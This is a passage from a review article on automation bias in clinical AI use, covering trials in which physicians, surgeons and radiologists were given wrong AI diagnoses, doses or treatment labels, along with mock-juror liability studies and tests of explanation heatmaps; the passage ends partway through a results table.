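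In Milan, the 180 readings were 30% of about 600, and 61 out of 600 is about 10%. For the British readers, a loss of four or five cancers in 60 cases is about 7.5%, although this is a net loss in the median score rather than a count of individual switches.

Even on the same basis, these numbers measure different things, so they can't establish that pathologists resist AI better than radiologists do. The pathology experiment counted a switch only when an estimate crossed 25%, so a pathologist could move a long way towards a bad estimate without being counted. In Milan, a move of one category was enough. The Milan researchers also altered recommendations on purpose, so some of the errors may have fallen on easy images that a real system would have read correctly, whereas the tumour-counting AI made its own mistakes, perhaps on images that people also found hard.

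The values in the last column also depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong, and in all these experiments it was wrong far more often than a hospital should expect. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies such reading experiments as signals rather than demonstrated effects, and contrasts them with a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in ordinary screening. In that trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

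In the Swedish trial, slightly fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds with AI-supported reading (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76 per 1,000). The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading could still have let a few more cancers through, but the increase would be much smaller than in the experiments.

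## Physicians and surgeons given wrong diagnoses and treatment advice

A physician who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to go back through the patient's history, the test results and the other possible explanations, which is most of the work the suggestion was meant to save. Checking an AI's mark on a mammogram is easier, because the radiologist can look at the spot again. Studies of how physicians and surgeons respond to wrong diagnoses and treatment advice have mostly used written cases about fictional patients.

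### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

The main randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. It enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

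In a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registration called for errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that trained doctors should be able to identify.

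Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group that received errors, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Wrong advice lowered these physicians' accuracy even though they had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

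The averages understate the drop in accuracy on the three flawed cases because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't affect the cases with sound advice, unadjusted top-choice accuracy on the flawed cases fell by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy on the flawed cases fell by about 41 points.

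The reasoning score includes points for the top diagnosis, so it is not fully independent of top-choice accuracy. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then named the likeliest one and suggested next steps. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry record, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or correct next step earned one. An April 2025 registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis two points. Under the 18-point weighting, the 14-point gap in reasoning scores largely reflects the fall in top-choice accuracy.

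### Whether wrong advice was worse than none

Everyone in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, offers a rough comparison. Among the 58 trained physicians who finished it, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The gap was 27.5 percentage points after adjustment.

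In the trial with planted errors, a gap of 14.0 points over six cases works out to 28 points on each flawed case. So physicians seem to have fallen about as far behind those with sound advice when their advice was wrong as when they had none. The comparison is shaky, because the trials involved different physicians, and those with unaltered advice scored much higher in the second trial than in the first. Still, it gives reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that the errors lowered scores "by inducing automation bias". Part of the gap, and perhaps most of it, may have arisen because the control group had correct answers to use on those cases and the other group did not.

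It also suggests that the planted errors were harder to catch than the researchers intended. If physicians would have struggled with these cases on their own, many may not have known enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and accepting it would be an ordinary mistake rather than automation bias. Some physicians may well have dropped a correct diagnosis because ChatGPT suggested another, but to count them, the researchers would have needed to record each physician's own diagnosis before showing the advice.

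The trial tested physicians and does not estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong, because the researchers chose how many recommendations would contain errors. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of the six cases.

Error rates in practice can be far lower. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a language model gave after flagging a possible mistake in a patient's record. They judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If each wrong recommendation lowered the score by 28 points, as in Pakistan, a 4.2% error rate would lower the average score by only 1.2 points. Physicians might check less when errors are that rare,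 and each error would then lower scores more. But the clinicians in this trial followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, although the experts considered most of it sound.

### Patients in the wrong category

Advice can also place a patient in a category, such as "likely to respond to this drug". A wrong category is hard to detect from one patient, because some patients in any group recover and others don't. Physicians could in principle detect the error by tracking the outcomes of many patients.

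For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used the survey platform Prolific to recruit people who said they worked as doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 223 participants, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

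The classification was unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment. At the end, participants rated the treatment's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

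| | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Treatment works, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Treatment does nothing, "high sensitivity" | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Treatment does nothing, "low sensitivity" | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants followed the AI's labels in both experiments. They treated far more of the patients labeled "high sensitivity" and thought the treatment worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing 60 patients whose recoveries were unrelated to its labels.

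The ratings hardly changed between the experiments, although the treatment's real effect fell from 50 to zero. The rating of 51.0 in the second row therefore looks like a coincidence rather than a good estimate, since participants behaving in much the same way gave 47.2 when the right answer was zero. For "high sensitivity" patients, both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Participants seem to have judged the treatment largely by how treated patients fared and to have made little use of the results for untreated patients.

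### How a useless treatment comes to look effective

A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when it does not. The second experiment shows how accurate observations can lead to this belief. The table gives the outcomes an average participant would have seen, calculated from the published treatment and recovery rates and rounded to whole patients.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
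|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 16 | 8 |
| Treated, did not recover | 7 | 3 |
| Untreated, recovered | 5 | 13 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 2 | 6 |

A physician who believes that patients labeled "high sensitivity" will respond to treatment has good reason to treat them, so she treats 23 of the 30. Most patients with this disease recover whether or not they are treated, and 16 of the 23 do. She therefore sees treatment and recovery together 16 times, compared with eight times in the other category. According to *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, people naturally give extra weight to such coincidences.

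To discover that the treatment is useless, she would have to notice that the untreated patients did just as well. But she left only seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, and she could easily dismiss five recoveries as luck. Acting on the label has also given her many cases that seem to confirm it.

Other research supports this account. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, students who had learned to pay attention to untreated cases developed weaker illusions, apparently in part because they gave the drug to fewer patients. Among the physicians who saw the useless treatment, those who treated more patients tended to rate it higher, especially for the "low sensitivity" category (correlation of 0.57).

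The AI is responsible for only part of the error. People develop causal illusions about ineffective treatments without any AI, so participants might have believed in this one even if the patients had not been labelled. The labels accounted for the difference of about 20 points between the two categories. They may not have needed to come from an AI to have this effect. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among anonymous internet users without presenting the classification as an AI's work, so physicians might defer just as much to a printed guideline.

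Participants may also have been right to follow the AI. They knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an established classification is often sensible, and that their results can't fully separate this from bias. This justification is reasonable for the first few patients but weaker by the sixtieth. It also does not explain why participants misjudged the treatment itself when they had just seen the outcomes.

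In the first experiment, where the drug worked, the wrong label would have harmed real patients. Participants withheld treatment from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and three of the others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this would have prevented roughly seven recoveries in the "low sensitivity" group and two in the other. A physician in a clinic would be even less likely to notice that the label was wrong, because she would see such patients over months, with different illnesses and treatments, and might never learn how some of them fared.

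### Surgeons judging advice on heart operations

The closest surgical evidence comes from *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Three senior cardiac surgeons wrote 15 difficult scenarios, each with a question and a reference answer, on topics such as planning an operation, interpreting blood-flow measurements and managing complications. Five other senior surgeons then rated five language models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. They gave each answer ten yes-or-no ratings, including whether it was safe for the patient and whether it was free of invented information.

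The surgeons rated the answers on their own judgment, then read the reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable (about 280) and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable (just under 100). On the five criteria that counted most towards the score, including patient safety, the figures were 10.16% and 3.68%.

A change from favourable to unfavourable means that a surgeon approved some aspect of an answer, then withdrew that approval after seeing an expert's reference answer. The reference answer gave no new facts about the patient, so in many of these cases the surgeon had probably missed a flaw in an answer that seemed sound.

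The 7.57% is a share of all ratings, including those on answers with nothing wrong, so it doesn't show how often surgeons missed a flaw. The patient safety ratings allow a rough estimate. In the second round, 49.3% of them were unfavourable, and 9.46% of all safety ratings had changed from favourable to unfavourable. Surgeons had therefore at first missed about one in five of the safety problems they eventually recognised (9.46 / 49.3 = 19%), and had caught the rest without help.

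Two of the 15 scenarios accounted for about 40% of the downward changes. One was about what size of ring to use to repair a leaking mitral valve. Four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm, but the reference answer was 36–38 mm. A ring that is too small can obstruct blood flow out of the heart. The other scenario involved a patient whose circulation was failing after a Fontan procedure, which sends blood from the body to the lungs without a pumping chamber to drive it. The patient needed more fluid, but GPT-4 recommended diuretics, which remove fluid and could have led to collapse.

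The main difficulty is that the surgeons often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their score was 0.08 in the first round and 0.13 in the second. Leon and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios, which may have several acceptable solutions. If so, a reference answer is one expert opinion among several, and a surgeon who changed her rating to match it may have been deferring to colleagues rather than recognising a mistake, though the instructions told surgeons to keep their independent judgment. A group that rated everything twice without seeing the reference answers would have shown how many ratings change anyway.

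The surgeons graded text about an imaginary patient and never had to choose a ring or order a drug, so the study does not measure what they would do in an operation. They also did not answer the questions themselves before reading the models' answers, so the study does not show whether the advice would have changed their plans. A surgeon who ticks "yes" beside a recommended ring size might still choose a different ring after measuring the patient's valve. On the other hand, a surgeon who asks a model for help with a real patient has no reference answer to read afterwards.

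The models were GPT-4, O1, O3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned for medicine. The paper appeared in May 2026, but these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the strongest current models are much better. The number of flawed answers is therefore out of date. The results on how well surgeons spot flaws may still hold, though the flaws that remain in better models could be harder to spot.

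### Fluent wording and apparent evidence

Leon and colleagues suspect that surgeons accepted bad answers because they were so well written. In the ring scenario, the models' answers explained the sizing step by step with specific anatomical references, which made a wrong number look carefully derived. GPT-4's advice to give diuretics appeared within an analysis that was otherwise mostly correct, so a surgeon who agreed with the rest could easily miss it.

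These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not vary the wording, and comparing the models offers a hint at most. Surgeons withdrew approval from 9.46% of their ratings for the weakest model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, and 6.49% for the strongest, O1. But O1's answers had far fewer flaws to miss, with a median score of 0.896 out of 1 against 0.521. Surgeons may therefore have been more likely to miss any given flaw in O1's answers, perhaps because the answers were polished or because a better model's remaining mistakes are more subtle.

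Physicians can follow AI advice even when it isn't written in fluent prose. In the Vinas experiments, they followed a bare label. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the advice was the model's choice from a list of possible answers, accompanied by passages from medical guidelines and a textbook but no argument from the model.

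In one experiment, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw answers from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from medical texts before a language model (here Llama-4 Scout) answers. CORA's wrong answers were real model errors. The physicians judged whether each retrieved passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

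Seventeen of those harmful switches came from the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, a rate of 35%. The other six came from the 473 decisions in which both had been right, a rate of 1.3%. Matching advice presumably made physicians less likely to switch, but the difference between the rates is large enough to suggest that the wrong advice caused most of the 17 switches.

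Physicians kept their correct answer over CORA's wrong one in 23 of 25 decisions when no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this was so.

The passages may not have caused all of this. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer might have read a vague passage generously. Physicians may also have been least sure of themselves on the questions where a passage looked misleading. Researchers could test this by randomly attaching different passages to the same wrong answer. They could test fluency in the same way, by randomly assigning physicians to see one wrong recommendation either as a bare label or in confident prose. *Augmentation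 or erosion?* found no study that had done this.

### Extreme doses in a simulated ward

Physicians are much better at rejecting advice that is badly wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers then showed them doses that they had invented but presented as an AI's recommendations. For two of the six patients, these doses were dangerously high or low.

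If a machine were about to carry out the recommendations, the physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a d′, the measure of sensitivity used for the gallbladder experiment, of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for the surgeons who judged cutting lines.

Several things made this task easier than spotting a subtly wrong diagnosis. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the result. The physicians had already chosen a dose, so they could see at once how far the AI's dose was from their own. They were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively.

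The physicians could also ask for a second opinion, which the written experiments did not offer. Junior physicians did so in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Overall, physicians stopped or sought a second opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. But when the researcher playing the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

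## Why wrong guidance is hard to notice

STITCHES reports that surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted most of the wrong cutting lines, whereas physicians in the intensive-care simulation said they would stop most of the unsafe doses. The tasks, participants and errors all differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why clinicians miss wrong guidance, but have tested few of them directly. Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from comparing experiments designed for other purposes.

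### Errors close to the right answer

People notice wrong advice when it differs from what they expected. A tenfold overdose stands out, but a cutting line 5 mm too low looks like something a colleague might have drawn. The radiologists in Milan had trouble noticing mammogram categories that were off by one. The SAGES white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, describes passive acceptance as particularly dangerous when the AI's output is plausible.

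This would explain why physicians noticed the wrong doses but surgeons didn't notice the wrong lines, but it is an inference. None of these experiments tested it directly by planting errors of several sizes in the same cases. The closest evidence is that the dermatology physicians who used CORA gave up correct answers far more often when a retrieved passage seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, though that comparison was not randomized.

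An AI error is especially hard to notice when the clinician has already made the same one. If a surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct and the overlay also labels it as the cystic duct, nothing on the screen will alert her to the mistake. The white paper also warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A surgeon may welcome the AI's output when it supports her reading of the anatomy and dismiss it when it doesn't.

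Agreement is much less reassuring if people and software fail on the same cases. Suppose a surgeon and an AI each pick the wrong one of two ducts 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases and both are right in 90.25%. The chance that they are wrong when they agree is:

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9025) = 0.28%

If the AI also makes half of the surgeon's errors, that chance rises more than ninefold, to 2.6%. Some overlap in their errors seems likely, since the colonoscopy software was slowest to draw boxes around many of the polyps that viewers were slowest to find.

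### The cost of checking

In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined verification complexity, or how hard it is to confirm that an automated output is right. Researchers had mostly linked automation bias to multitasking. But *Stuck on Suggestions* recounts that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps partly because the output is hard to check.

Lyell's own experiment indirectly supports this. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected how many automation bias errors participants made. That counts against the idea that people follow wrong alerts mainly because they are overloaded, but it doesn't establish that verification is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only how long it took to check.

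Even a quick check may not seem worth the time. Suppose an overlay is wrong once in 200 times and a careful look catches half of its errors. The surgeon then makes 400 checks for every error she catches. At 30 seconds each, those checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is easy to justify if the error would have led her to cut a bile duct, but much harder if it would only have led her to remove a harmless polyp.

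Sometimes clinicians lack the information they need to notice that guidance is wrong, however much time they have. This was a problem for the surgeons who judged still frames, and for the physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues whenever they had only one patient's outcome to judge by.

### Attention after a run of correct outputs

Almost all of those 400 checks would find nothing wrong, which gives the surgeon a reason to stop making them. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their limited attention. When a system is repeatedly right, its user shifts attention to tasks that seem to need it more. Because errors are rare, she may not notice for a long time that she is checking too little.

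*The digital scalpel*, an article on surgical innovation, applies this account to surgery and predicts that surgeons will be more tempted to defer to AI as it becomes more reliable. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds that fatigue and having too many tasks make complacency worse. Both argue from other fields, such as aviation, rather than from tests on surgeons.

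The clinical experiments don't isolate the effect of a run of correct outputs. The pretend mammography AI gave ten correct suggestions before its first wrong one, but no group started with an error, so the effect of those ten is unknown. In Montreal, the benefit of colonoscopy software disappeared after an endoscopist's third procedure of the day. This is consistent with such an effect, but the endoscopists may instead have got tired of false alarms.

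The British screening readers' recalls fell sharply on the cancers the AI missed, but eye tracking showed little change in their gaze. Reduced attention could still explain this if, as Skitka and colleagues suggest in a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, automated cues make people less likely either to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. That is plausible, but it makes the attention account hard to disprove, because researchers who cannot detect inattention from gaze may end up inferring it from the errors it is supposed to explain.

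A person's stated trust also doesn't reliably predict what they will do. The students in Skitka's study followed an aid even though they underrated it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the AI they used significantly predicted how often they gave the treatment.

### Advice seen first

Anchoring is the tendency for an early piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, when they found that even an irrelevant number could shift people's estimates. An AI's figure could similarly shift the judgement of a clinician who sees it before thinking about the case.

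*Stuck on Suggestions* reports anchoring among its pathologists, whose final estimates of tumour cells gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. But the paper also notes that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people typically give it only about 30%. The pathologists' behaviour is therefore consistent with anchoring, but it doesn't show that they relied on the AI too much.

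A better test is to compare advice shown before a person's own judgement with advice shown after it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites research in which people relied on AI more if they saw its recommendation before forming a view. The Milan experiment offers little support for this. Without heatmaps, wrong categories misled radiologists about as often when shown after their own judgement as when shown before it.

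The comparison included only six radiologists and used different cases in each condition, so it can't rule out anchoring. It does suggest that advice can mislead people even after they have reached the right answer.

### Silence as a sign of safety

The absence of an alert may mislead people more than a wrong alert does. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

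Mammography provides the best evidence that a missing prompt can mislead clinicians more than a wrong one. The British screening readers did much worse on cancers the AI missed, while its false marks did not hurt their performance nearly as much. In Skitka's simulation, however, students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed events that came without a prompt, so missing prompts are not always more misleading. Mammogram readers may be unusually vulnerable to them because most of the women they screen are healthy and they are used to dismissing false marks.

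Relying on silence is reasonable if the software rarely misses anything. Suppose one in ten places where a surgeon might open the bone lies over an artery. The software marks 90% of those places and wrongly marks 10% of the safe ones. The chance that an unmarked place lies over an artery is:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.2%

In testing before its first use on patients, the pituitary software found less than a seventh of the carotid area. If it found exactly a seventh and made the same share of false marks, the chance that the carotid lay under unmarked bone would be 9.6%, barely below the surgeon's initial 10%, but unmarked bone would look the same on the screen in both cases.

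This mechanism is still inferred for surgery, because none of the surgical experiments tested whether surgeons would cut a structure when the overlay omitted its usual marking.

### Sharp lines and exact numbers

A computer can draw a thin, steady outline on an image even when the outline's position is a guess. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that a system used during an operation should detect when the image is outside its competence, and should not give an authoritative-looking recommendation when it is very uncertain. This is the reviewers' opinion rather than an experimental result.

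Hiding an AI's uncertainty seems to affect how much clinicians trust it, but the effect on their errors is less clear. Endoscopists classifying polyps saw an AI label that could change, and they followed it less often when the AI seemed uncertain. A steady label would have hidden that clue. In a more direct test in pituitary surgery, confidence labels and an explanation of the model lowered trust in the worst outlines but did not significantly improve average accuracy.

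Surgical graphics can also hide depth. Engelsberg Ideas' *Surgery and the limits of the robotic ideal* points out that keyhole surgeons have to judge three-dimensional objects on a flat television screen. An outline may sit exactly over a duct in the picture without showing whether the duct is 2 mm or 10 mm below the instrument's tip.

### Harm that appears later

A surgeon learns little from an error if she finds out about it days later. In one of the operations shown in the EUREKA trial, nobody knew about the ureter injury for two days. By then, the surgeon may not remember what was on the screen when the injury happened. If she follows a bad line and the patient is unharmed, she may conclude that the line was good.

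Serious injuries are also too rare for one surgeon to learn from. At the usual rates, a surgeon who removes 50 gallbladders a year would cause a major bile duct injury about once every 6 to 13 years. Even if an overlay doubled that rate, she could use it for several years without noticing a problem.

None of the experiments covered here compared early and late feedback. Vinas and colleagues showed physicians the outcome for each patient immediately, and most still failed to see that the AI's categories were useless, so delayed feedback can't be the only reason wrong guidance is hard to notice. But the feedback in that study was much subtler than what a surgeon might see after cutting the wrong duct, such as leaking bile.

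### What is different about operating

A surgeon following an AI overlay may never reach an obvious moment to ask whether the guidance is right. A radiologist finishes a case by recording a decision, but a surgeon makes hundreds of small movements, each dependent on the one before, while the overlay moves with the picture. If she starts dissecting in the wrong place, she also changes what she sees next, and a wrongly exposed duct can start to look like the one she meant to expose.

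A radiologist who misses something may get another chance at a later scan, but some surgical steps, such as cutting a duct, can't be reversed. A surgeon who is unsure before such a step can stop, call a colleague or switch to an open operation, but wrong guidance may make her less likely to do so.

In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. Access to the AI's advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. People with access were correct about a third as often as those without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.

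The participants were not clinicians, and declining to answer a question is much easier than halting an operation. Still, the experiments suggest a danger that acceptance rates don't measure. A surgeon with no opinion of her own has no correct judgement to abandon, but a wrong line can still cause an injury if it leads her to continue when she would otherwise have stopped.

The surgeon's evidence is often poor too. In keyhole surgery she feels the tissue only through long instruments, and on many robots she barely feels it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* lists blood, smoke and constantly deforming tissue among the obstacles to AI guidance in heart operations. These also obstruct the surgeon's view, so the guidance is likely to fail when she is least able to check it.

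Other people in the room may also miss the error, because they may be watching the same overlay. Suppose two surgeons would each accept a wrong line 60.6% of the time, the rate in the gallbladder experiment. If they judge independently, both would accept it about 37% of the time. If the overlay misleads both in the same way, that figure could be as high as 60.6%, in which case the second surgeon adds no protection.

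The assistant also has to speak up and be heard. Clanahan and Awad note in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* (2023) that robotic surgery cuts the surgeon off from the usual exchange of looks and sounds in the operating room. A colleague can also make matters worse. In the intensive-care simulation, the "nurse" persuaded two junior physicians to accept an unsafe dose. Nobody appears to have tested how a surgical team responds to a wrong overlay on a shared screen.

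### Legal pressure to agree

A clinician may suspect that the AI is wrong but follow it anyway because she fears the consequences of overruling it. In November, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on experiments with mock jurors that suggest this fear is justified. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the research, and the main trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

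Researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to consider two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five versions. One version had no AI, and the other four differed in what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. The table shows the brain bleed results, which come mostly from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

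| What jurors were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. They were more lenient if they knew how often the AI made mistakes.

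In each case, the radiologist had missed something real. The jurors never judged a doctor who harmed a patient by following a wrong alert, so the trial can't show that following AI is legally safe. In radiology it often is, because a doctor who accepts a false alarm usually just orders another test. An unnecessary scan may be bad for the patient, but it rarely leads to disaster. A surgeon who accepts a wrong cutting line may cause the injury herself, so she has much less legal reason to follow the AI.

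A follow-up study with 282 participants used the same brain bleed (Penn State Health News, *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This is close to the 56% for radiologists without AI in the earlier trial, so an independent first reading may remove most of the added blame for overruling the AI.

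Reading about a case is very different from sitting through a trial, and most malpractice claims settle out of court. Neither experiment measured whether doctors defer to AI because they fear a lawsuit. There is therefore better evidence that a legal incentive exists than that it affects patients.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes how surgeons can be blamed whether they follow AI advice or reject it. The surgeon remains the final decision-maker, and a court can find her negligent for "blindly" following a flawed recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software. The white paper also cites a survey of the public in which clinicians who refused an AI's suggestion to depart from standard care were no safer from blame if the patient did badly.

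Developers can also be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, and hospitals can be liable for using a system they have not vetted. Few precedents show how courts would divide the blame. The "reasonably prudent surgeon" test makes a subtle error easier to defend in court than an obvious one, although the subtle error may injure the patient just as badly.

Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on the wording, such a law might protect a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who overrules correct advice, which would give doctors more reason to defer to the AI.

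### Experts who reject good advice

Clinicians also ignore AI when it is right, as some of the gallbladder surgeons, pituitary experts and primary-care clinicians did. Self-confidence partly explains this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. The paper also cites a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when software suggested a different one. Confidence can lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad, unless they are most confident when they are right.

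Ziadeh and Knoche make a broader case that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies of AI assistance they collected, in medicine and other fields, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. Three with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. (Those groups add up to ten rather than nine, so the count is a little loose.)

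Their explanation is that people check more carefully when they care about the result. The study by Marcoccia and colleagues provides some support. Participants followed the AI less and were more accurate when they were rewarded for right answers and penalized for wrong ones. Even then, they said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

But motivation can't be the whole explanation, because the British screening readers were experienced and doing a task close to their daily work. The survey also counts studies without weighting them by size, and a small study can easily fail to detect a real bias. Studies with experts usually also had realistic tasks, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

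The kind of error may matter as much as the kind of person. The intensive-care physicians had already chosen a dose when they saw a very different one, so they had their own choice to defend. The British readers saw only that a mark was missing, which didn't openly contradict them. The Milan radiologists fit this pattern less well, because they gave up a correct category in a third of readings after the AI contradicted them. Perhaps a difference of one category seemed too small to dispute.

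## Design and training measures that have been tested

A measure that stops surgeons from following wrong guidance may also make them ignore good guidance. A fair test has to count both effects, along with the time and attention the measure requires, and few tests have done all of this. In most tests, physicians or radiologists judged cases on a screen at a desk, so conclusions about the operating room are largely inferences.

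### Explaining the advice

A clinician who can see why a system reached its conclusion might notice when the reason is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

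Participants saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice the problem.

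Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it rose or fell with AI, in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
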